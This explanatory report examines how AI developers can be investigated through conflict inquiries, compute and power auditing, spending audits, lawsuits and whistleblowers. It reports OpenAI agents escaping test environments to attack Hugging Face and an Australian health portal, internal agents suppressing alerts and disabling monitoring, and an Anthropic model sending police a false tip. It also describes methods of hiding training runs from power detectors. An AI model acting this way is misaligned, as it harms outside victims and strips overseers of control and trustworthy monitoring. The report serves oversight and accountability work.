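On September 10, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, suggesting that a $200 million Pentagon contract might be another case of Musk "improperly benefitting from his time in government" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). FedScoop reports that she asked dozens of questions and set a deadline of September 24.

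Musk's ownership of xAI and his government job are documented, but it has not been established that he or his staff influenced the award. He left government two months before the announcement, although officials may have started choosing companies before he left. The programme also included his rivals, which makes special treatment less likely, but an official could still have added xAI to a list it would not otherwise have made. The Pentagon's files should show when xAI entered the process and whether the same people judged it by the same criteria as the other companies.

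DOGE's use of Grok raises a more direct question, because Musk was still in government at the time. In May 2025 Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* described earlier reporting that his team was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data, possibly in breach of conflict-of-interest law. The White House had said that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to decide whether he had one.

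Warren's next letter on Grok was mainly about safety. In March 2026 she asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had given Grok access to classified systems, reportedly despite concerns from several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), she feared that Grok lacked adequate guardrails. If the agencies did object, their objections are better evidence of danger than Musk's shareholding, which is a reason to ask whether officials would have overruled the same objections to a rival's product.

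### A motive does not make a system unsafe

A conflict-of-interest inquiry does not show whether an official chose a safe product. An official with a conflict can still choose a good product, and an inquiry would find no conflict when an honest official chose a dangerous one out of haste or ignorance. In the invented hospital case, the official's shares explain why the contract went to the wrong company, but the choice was unsafe because the rival's system made fewer errors, and someone has to measure those errors to establish that.

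Conflict inquiries are more useful for deciding which systems to audit. An audit office that can retest only ten of an agency's 100 AI systems could start with any bought by an official who had a stake in the seller. This would be a poor guide if many officials had small holdings in large technology companies through pension funds, so the office should ignore interests too small to sway anyone.

An investigator also needs to know what the decision-maker knew. If a manager whose large bonus depended on a launch approved the model after reading a bad test result, the case is much stronger than if the manager never saw the result. An inquiry therefore needs the decision records as well as a list of investments. The table lists what would help answer the main open questions.

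| Open question | Records that would help | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman influence the terms offered to Helion before he stepped aside? | Drafts of the proposal, messages, the recusal notice, board minutes | OpenAI |
| Did the Safety and Security Committee know in June 2026 that agents were escaping their test environment? | Incident logs and the committee's papers, compared by date | OpenAI and its foundation |
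| Did Sacks stay within his waivers? | His disclosure report, calendars and policy memos | The White House |
| Did xAI get special treatment? | Score sheets and security approvals for xAI and its rivals | The Pentagon |

Records are incomplete because people often settle delicate matters in conversation. Sworn testimony can fill some of the gaps, since witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side can press them for details. Musk lost his private lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, but the case made public Kolter's account of the two delayed models and Brockman's stakes in Altman's family fund and in two start-ups backed by Altman. A public body with the power to question the same people under oath could have asked Kolter which models his committee delayed and why.

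The files on the other companies are as important as the Grok file, but investigators may forget to ask for them. An investigator who reads only the Grok file may take an overruled objection as a sign of favouritism. If officials also overruled similar objections to the other companies' products, the problem is a careless approval process, which may be worse for safety.

Lawmakers could also make these inquiries easier to start. When a company hires lawyers to investigate its leaders, lawmakers could require the company to get a written report and keep it for regulators. They could also make public the financial disclosures of any adviser who gets a waiver, with home addresses and account numbers removed. An outsider could then check the facts the waiver depends on without having to persuade a congressional committee to take an interest.

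## Can reviews of computing power, energy and spending reveal safety failures?

A developer that trains a model in secret still needs chips, electricity and money, and an auditor can look for those. A conflict-of-interest inquiry is unlikely to find such a model because it starts from a person and a decision that somebody already knows about.

Compute accounting compares a company's computing capacity with its reported work to find hidden activity, but researchers have tested its newer tools mainly on single chips and simulated data centres. Energy and water reviews examine what data centres take from the grid and local supplies, and value-for-money audits assess whether a public body got enough for what it spent.

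### Compute accounting, step by step

The auditor starts by counting the chips a company can use, both owned and rented. Some developers mainly rent computing power from cloud providers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from the research institute Epoch AI, so the auditor needs the providers' bills as well as a list of the chips the company owns. The bills have the advantage that the developer did not write them. A company could divide its work among several providers to stay unnoticed, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that providers share information.

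Outside estimates offer a rough check on the count. Epoch AI estimates from the disclosed power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI is much less sure about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, because it is unclear how much of their parent companies' computing power they use.

Next, the auditor measures how much the chips ran. The usual unit is the chip-hour, meaning one chip in use for one hour, and cloud providers also bill by it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the units that power the servers, with tamper-evident seals and cameras to discourage interference. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

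Laws such as the Illinois act set their thresholds in computing operations, so the auditor has to convert chip use into operations. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the number of seconds it ran and its utilisation (the share of peak speed it achieves). Training commonly achieves about half of peak speed, according to Baker and colleagues.

The auditor then matches this total to the training runs, experiments and customer services that the company declares, and can check a sample by reading the code and logs or by rerunning part of the work. Even an honest declaration may not match the total, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who accepted "repeated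 calculations" as an explanation without checking would leave room for a hidden run half the size of the declared one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes privacy-preserving receipts for each piece of work. If the receipts added up to the data centres' full capacity, a company could prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold.

Finally, the auditor examines any computing power still unaccounted for. It could come from idle chips, hardware faults, abandoned experiments, badly labelled jobs or a hidden training run. The auditor's assumptions also matter, because if the auditor assumes that every chip ran close to its peak, an honest company will seem to have done work that it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that companies can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient companies to reach it.

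### How much can a small gap hide?

A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours). Suppose it cannot account for 5% of them, or 43.8 million. A training run on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, so six such runs could go undetected.

| Unexplained share | Unexplained chip-hours | Hidden runs that would fit |
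|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.8 million | 6 |
| 2% | 17.5 million | 2 |
| 1% | 8.8 million | 1 |
| 0.5% | 4.4 million | None of that size, though 6,000 chips could run for 30 days |

Whether 5% is too much depends on how large a model the auditor is looking for. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves half of it, one of these runs takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the gap could hide six such models. All six together would take about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, still below the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶.

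The same percentage gap could conceal far more computing at a larger company. With 1.7 million such chips, a gap of only 1% over a year would come to about 149 million chip-hours, enough for 20 of the runs or for a single model well above the Illinois threshold. An auditor should therefore set the largest acceptable gap in chip-hours or operations rather than as a percentage.

More frequent checks also help. Over 30 days, the 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours, and a 5% gap is 3.6 million. A run on 10,000 chips would use twice that in that time, so it would stand out in a monthly account but not in a yearly one. A company could still hide the run by using fewer chips, but training would take longer.

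The auditor should also ask where and when the unexplained chip-hours were used. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so unexplained hours scattered across 50 buildings are less worrying than the same number in one building over one month.

Compute accounting does not show whether declared work is safe. OpenAI launched the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the test's chip-hours would have matched a declared activity, and an auditor checking only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

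### Can a power meter find undeclared training?

Much of the research on verifying computing use is intended for international treaties. Treaty inspectors cannot trust the software on a rival country's chips, so researchers want to measure something the operator cannot easily falsify, such as the electricity the chips draw.

Different kinds of computing work draw power in different patterns. In an experiment on one Nvidia H200 chip, reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a detector distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. Inspectors are more likely to have a meter on a whole building than on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector designed for that case. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging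 results about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the building's power use.

In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight methods of hiding training sometimes defeated it. That method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the method also required 93% to 267% more computing power to get the same result. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measurements from a real data centre and that other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the detector.

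An inspector could instead record the power pattern of permitted work and look for anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single chip running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals. The monitor could also miss hidden training, without any sign of failure, if the operator had secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording "permitted" work.

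These methods identify the type of work. Measuring how much work the chips did is harder, because the energy per operation varies with the chip's settings and the precision of the numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power reading would fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work, which is possible because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. With all the extra checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

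For the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips, 5.9 per cent of a year's capacity is about 52 million chip-hours, enough for seven hidden runs. This is an upper limit on what a cheat could hide. Even so, a power meter alone cannot account for computing use to within a few per cent, so auditors also need other records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would store a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produced that traffic. The proposal does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

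Baker and colleagues rely more on people to find a whole hidden data centre. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, as well as the people who build the sites and supply the equipment. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, while the researchers expect that operators could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. A company could still confine a secret project to a few loyal staff.

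An auditor inside a cooperative company has an easier job than a treaty inspector and can start without new sensors. The auditor can compare logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips with cloud invoices, electricity bills and chip purchases. This would catch a forgotten project or a clumsy attempt to hide one, but probably not a company that falsified several of these records. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take a company's claims about computing use largely on trust.

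### Did OpenAI give its safety team the promised 20%?

The same records can show whether a company kept its promises. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Baker and colleagues cite the report as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

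An auditor would first have to settle what OpenAI had promised. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. On those figures, 20% of the 2023 capacity is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 capacity, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of the total fell sharply. The 20% may have applied to a larger base, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

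The period is also ambiguous. "Over the next four years" could mean 20% in each year or a total of 20% spent gradually, which would average 5% a year. Because these readings differ fourfold, the pledge is a poor criterion for an audit. A company that wants credit for such a pledge should state the total, the period and the minimum for each year.

The auditor also needs to know what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer reports that safety teams used 20% of its research computing. The auditor randomly samples those chip-hours, checks what jobs they ran and finds that a quarter went on making a chatbot more pleasant to use. The real figure is then about 15%. Requests matter as well as use, because a team that expects refusals may stop asking. A log of what the superalignment team requested, what it received and who refused its requests would have settled much of the dispute.

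Public figures since then are too coarse for this test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and running its products, but this does not separate safety work from other research. People have therefore looked for substitutes. Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

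Headcounts and grades do not show how a company divides its computing power among its teams. If California's lawmakers adopt their advisers' proposal on disclosing computing use, they could require companies to report the share spent on safety research in the same disclosure. A company that promised 20% and delivered 5% would have a governance failure, whatever the quality of the research. A high figure would not prove that a company was safe, since a team can waste computing power and some important checks, such as interviewing staff about a release, need none.

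### What energy and water reviews have found

Energy and water reviews have not publicly exposed an AI safety failure, and they mostly cover other subjects. GAO's 2025 review for Congress, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, found that generative AI uses a lot of energy and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. GAO says estimates of the effects vary widely because so little data is available. According to 404 Media, GAO staff interviewed officials, companies and academics, held a meeting of experts and read existing research. They did not audit a developer's meters or records, so the review could not have found an undeclared training run.

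The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request, but do not have to publish them. If a developer does not know how much energy a model used, the act lets it estimate the amount from the computing resources. That estimate cannot be used to check the computing figure, because both come from the same record. An electricity meter reading would provide an independent check. If a developer declared 10²⁵ operations and the meter showed enough energy for three times as many, the AI Office would have reason to question the declared figure.

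Texas has collected far more information, and its experience suggests how regulators can get answers. When the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's utility regulator, asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to audit new data centres and to stop connecting them until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that companies were asking to connect projects that would need 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90% of these requests.

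The auditors asked more than 250 questions this time, and 95% of projects answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The two surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, but the obvious explanation for most of the change is that companies could no longer connect to the grid without answering. Publication is still voluntary, and by December 3 only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to letting ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT was due to finish the audit by December 10.

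The governor's pressure also weakened before the audit ended. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits that data centres needed, but it was issuing them again by November 16, with the full findings still weeks away. This did not reopen the grid, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, which as of November 28 had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause on data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

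Abbott's list of required information covers money, power, water, noise, ownership and effects on neighbours, but not what the computers will run or who will check it. A company could provide everything on the list and then train a dangerous model on the site.

The answers could still help an AI auditor with the first step of compute accounting. The auditor could check a state list of large sites, with their owners and peak power, for any missing from the developer's own list. Water records could provide a second check, because chips that use more power than a company reports also need more cooling.

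The list would have gaps. A building's owner may be a landlord, so the state would need to ask who rents the computing power. Sites that generate all their own electricity may not be covered, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The list could also miss smaller sites. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s comes to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, including everything else in the building. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the worked example would need only 11 megawatts, far less than the large projects Texas is most worried about.

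### Does poor value for money go with poor risk control?

Public auditors reviewing spending might find unsafe AI by accident if agencies that cannot say what a system is for also cannot say what could go wrong with it. Two agencies in the earlier audits fit this pattern. The IRS had gaps in both its statements of expected benefits and its impact assessments, and the SBA had weak control of its IT spending and no process for identifying high-impact AI.

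Evidence from two agencies is not enough to show that the problems are connected. Auditors tend to choose agencies where they expect problems, so they will often find several kinds at once. To test the link, an auditor needs to look at every system in an agency, including the well-documented ones. Suppose an agency has 100 systems, of which 30 lack a record of benefits and 40 lack a risk assessment. If the two gaps were unrelated, about 12 systems would have both. If the auditor found 25 with both, 83% of the systems without a benefit record would also lack a risk assessment, compared with 21% of the others. An overlap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

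The IRS could run this test today by matching the benefits column of its inventory with its impact assessments. The five models that TIGTA examined are too few for the test. More than a quarter of the inventory's entries lack a statement of benefits, so one or two of any five would probably lack one anyway.

Even if poor records and safety failures are linked, both might result from something else. An office that has lost half its staff will probably neglect its cost and benefit records as well as its risk assessments. Missing benefit records would then help reviewers decide where to look, but making the office write them would not make the system safer.

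The Swedish audit of automated decisions found greater efficiency but too little checking of results, which suggests that efficiency is not a reliable sign of good control. Weak control can even make an agency look more efficient, since it saves money when it stops paying people to review automated decisions.

Value-for-money audits reveal more about safety when they count a system's mistakes. TIGTA came close to doing this in 2025 when it reported on tax examinations that led to no changes, because the same figure measures both wasted staff time and possible harm to honest taxpayers.

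In the invented case of the benefits agency, the share of honest claims that the fraud tool flagged rose from 4% to 8%. With 100,000 honest claims a year, at $150 per investigation, the annual cost of needless investigations would rise from $600,000 to $1.2 million. An auditor with no interest in AI could notice the extra $600,000 and ask what had happened in June. The agency's accounts would not show how the delays harmed claimants, so the auditor would have to ask them.

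## What do investigations with legal force find that audits miss?

Legal investigators can demand documents, question people under oath and sue, so they should be able to find things that a company keeps from its auditors. A company that refuses to answer an auditor risks a critical report, while one that refuses an attorney general may have to explain itself to a judge. In 2026 California's attorney general said OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times. His office had much less success finding out what happened each time.

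### What the law adds to an auditor's questions

If an auditor asks a developer for the log of every time an agent left its test environment and the company sends a two-page summary, the auditor can report that the company withheld the log, or resign. An attorney general can serve a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and ask a judge to enforce it if the company refuses. The company can argue that the demand is too broad or covers confidential advice from its lawyers. If the judge disagrees and the company still refuses, it can be fined for contempt of court. Testimony under oath also puts pressure on individuals, because a manager who knowingly lies commits a crime.

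Apart from the European Commission, the public bodies in this table are American. Their counterparts elsewhere may have different powers.

| Who checks | Compel documents? | Take sworn testimony? | Inspect without notice? | See unredacted material? | Publish? | Punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted auditor | No, though the Illinois act entitles auditors to what they reasonably need | No | Only if the contract allows it | If the company or a law allows it | Usually after the company's redactions | No |
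| Inspector general | Yes, including from suppliers | Yes, but few can force a witness to appear | Within its own agency | Yes | Yes, with some redactions | No; refers suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| National audit office (GAO) | From agencies, and from some suppliers | Rarely | Rarely; it usually arranges visits | Usually | Yes, except for secret material | No |
| State attorney general (California) | Yes | Yes | Only with a search warrant | Yes, unless a court protects the material | Mainly through court filings | Sues; a court decides the penalty |
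| Federal regulator (Federal Trade Commission) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except lawyers' confidential advice | Complaints and reports, but not confidential company records | Orders and lawsuits; seldom a fine for a first deceptive practice |
| Parliamentary committee (US Congress) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for defying the committee |
| European Commission (general-purpose models) | Yes | No | No, but it can demand access to a model | Yes | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can restrict a model |

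None of these bodies can routinely visit a frontier developer unannounced. Members of Congress often start with a letter, which a company can ignore until a committee issues a subpoena.

Facebook's privacy audits show how an investigator can succeed where an auditor fails. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Facebook to hire an independent assessor of its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC examined the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the controls were working effectively. During those years Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Newspapers reported the full story in March 2018, with the help of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The FTC then investigated, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges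 that it had broken the order. The FTC had powers that PwC lacked, but it needed information from journalists and an insider to know what to investigate.

### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack, informed it days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. This is useful because METR's investigation had left out the time to detection, though it is the company's own account.

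OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around October 1. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, in the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report.

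The state argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people.

Several of the state's allegations concern governance failures that METR's investigation was too narrow to test. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. To prove that OpenAI ignored a warning, the state would need to show who saw the warning and what they did next.

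The figure of 80 counts cases that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. "Loss of control" might cover both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and one that broke into another company. The number of tests is not public, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this and cites an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

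The true number could be higher than 80, since OpenAI can count only incidents it knows about. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press report *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, published by Scripps News.

The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows of. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also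 points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

The lawsuit may produce more than the subpoenas did. Before a trial, each side can demand evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could give a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Fifteen other states have told the company to preserve its Hugging Face records. But if the two sides settle before trial, much of the evidence might stay private.

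The fines might be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for instance one violation for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. As of late November, no court had ruled on the claims.

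A court can also order an audit. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary injunction (a court order that applies while a case continues) to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Under such an order, the company could not end the oversight at will.

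### The federal, Australian and European inquiries

The FTC began an industry-wide inquiry in the summer of 2026. It became public in late September, when the New York Post reported it and an official confirmed it to Reuters. The official said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

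On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and for some of the companies' marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Asking for marketing material is sensible because the agency polices deception and can compare what a company told its customers with the company's own records. An auditor could make the same comparison, but only with the records the company provided.

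The FTC also plans to question METR, whose private report on the Hugging Face attack contains passages that OpenAI kept out of the public version. The agency could read those passages without asking OpenAI.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after OpenAI and the victim had disclosed it. A senator can hold public hearings and draw attention to a problem, but cannot order a company to change its tests.

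Australian parliamentarians held a hearing on the OpenAI agent that opened files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got into the portal in June, but the public learned of it only in late September, according to press reports cited in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Australian committees can order witnesses to appear, and a company that defies parliament can be fined up to A$25,000, but the committees have no practical way to enforce an order against an executive in San Francisco. A parliament can still question its own officials about when they learned of the intrusion and what the agent saw, which a private auditor in California could not do.

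The European Commission's powers are better suited to getting information from a foreign company. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models who ignore its requests for information or give incomplete or misleading answers. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An official who wanted a complete list of incidents could therefore threaten a fine for leaving one out without first persuading a judge, though the company could challenge the fine in court afterwards.

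Private organisations can also sue. Four days before California filed its case, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same consumer law. They cite incidents at several companies, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. If the case reaches discovery, it could expose records at companies that California has not sued.

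None of these inquiries appears to have begun with an auditor's finding. Victims, journalists and the companies themselves revealed most of the incidents. CNA reports that AI firms often disclosed them weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Auditors have a modest record of exposing fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17%, the news media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

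The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases that the association's members investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and just over half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 14% and external auditors 3%. Most of these cases involved people who stole from or cheated their own employer, with a median loss of $145,000. The 2010 study is closer to the problem at an AI company, where the worry is that senior managers might mislead outsiders on the company's behalf.

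The shares do not measure how much fraud audits prevent. Suppose 100 companies would each hide a serious problem if nobody audited them, and the prospect of an audit deters 60. Of the 40 that go ahead, auditors expose four, other people expose 16, and nobody discovers the rest. The auditors' share is four of the 20 exposed cases, or 20%, although audits stopped or exposed 64 of the 100. The trial in Gujarat found this kind of effect, since some factories cut their pollution when their auditors became more honest.

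A low share is not evidence that audits deter fraud, either. Auditors might catch few frauds because few companies dare to commit them, or because the audits are poor. Undetected frauds are also missing from both sets of figures. In *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many there are by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed. These companies had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. From the additional fraud that came to light, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected.

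The 2010 study does show the value of information from insiders. In healthcare, where a US law lets people who report fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their job for exposing the fraud.

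### Protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees need only reasonable cause for their belief. They can sue over retaliation, and once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

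Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses a director, the company does not share it with that director.

The Illinois act also protects employees who raise concerns. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

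California's whistleblower protections have gaps. SB 53 may not protect an engineer who maintains the billing system and notices a large unexplained training run, because safety is not part of the job. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not cover contractors or former employees, although the state's advisers want to include them. Its list of people an employee may tell omits outside auditors and assessors, so an OpenAI researcher has clearer protection when reporting a danger to the attorney general than when reporting it to METR. The three dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this difference could matter. California also offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the healthcare law.

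### How a tip can direct an audit

An auditor who samples a company's decisions can easily miss a single serious violation, but an employee who knows which release broke the rules can point the auditor to it.

Suppose a tester reports that a manager left a bad biological-risk result out of the board's briefing on one model. If the auditor asks only for that model's file, the manager may guess who complained. The auditor can instead request the files for ten models, including that one, and compare each model's raw results with the board's papers. This hides the source and shows whether the omission was isolated. The tester might have misunderstood, for example if the board received the result in a later paper, so the auditor should report a finding only if the documents support it.

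An auditor can also check the records of the internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires, which should include each report, the monthly updates and the quarterly papers for directors. If the channel received 12 reports and the directors heard about nine, the auditor can ask about the other three. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports in a year, that also deserves attention, since staff may not know about the channel or may not trust it.

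A state could help auditors by passing them tips. The California Department of Justice has invited anyone with information about cybersecurity incidents to contact it. But an attorney general preparing a lawsuit may prefer to keep a tip confidential, and a company's auditor may not be the right person to receive it. A public body that assigned auditors could use tips to choose which models to examine, without telling the company why.

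### The drawbacks of compulsion

Legal investigations are slow. METR and Redwood Research published their account of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, while California took four months to file a lawsuit and may need years to finish it. FTC inquiries can also take years, according to Myrow. OpenAI is training new models in the meantime, so a judge could order changes to a testing system the company no longer uses. An early court order would be faster, but the state would have to ask for it before it had much evidence.

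Companies are also more guarded when the law compels them to cooperate. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research more than 70,000 messages and files, although no law required it to. California's attorney general, who had subpoena power, says he received a few dozen redacted messages. The comparison is not entirely fair. OpenAI limited the assessors to one incident and controlled what they published, and California sued less than two months after its October subpoena. But a company has good reason to be more careful with someone who may sue it. Its lawyers will review every answer, and its staff may stop writing down their doubts.

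The same caution could spread to voluntary assessments. If the FTC forces METR to describe what it saw inside OpenAI, developers may show assessors less. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving auditors a legal right of access, so that a company could not respond to a subpoena by shutting out its auditor.

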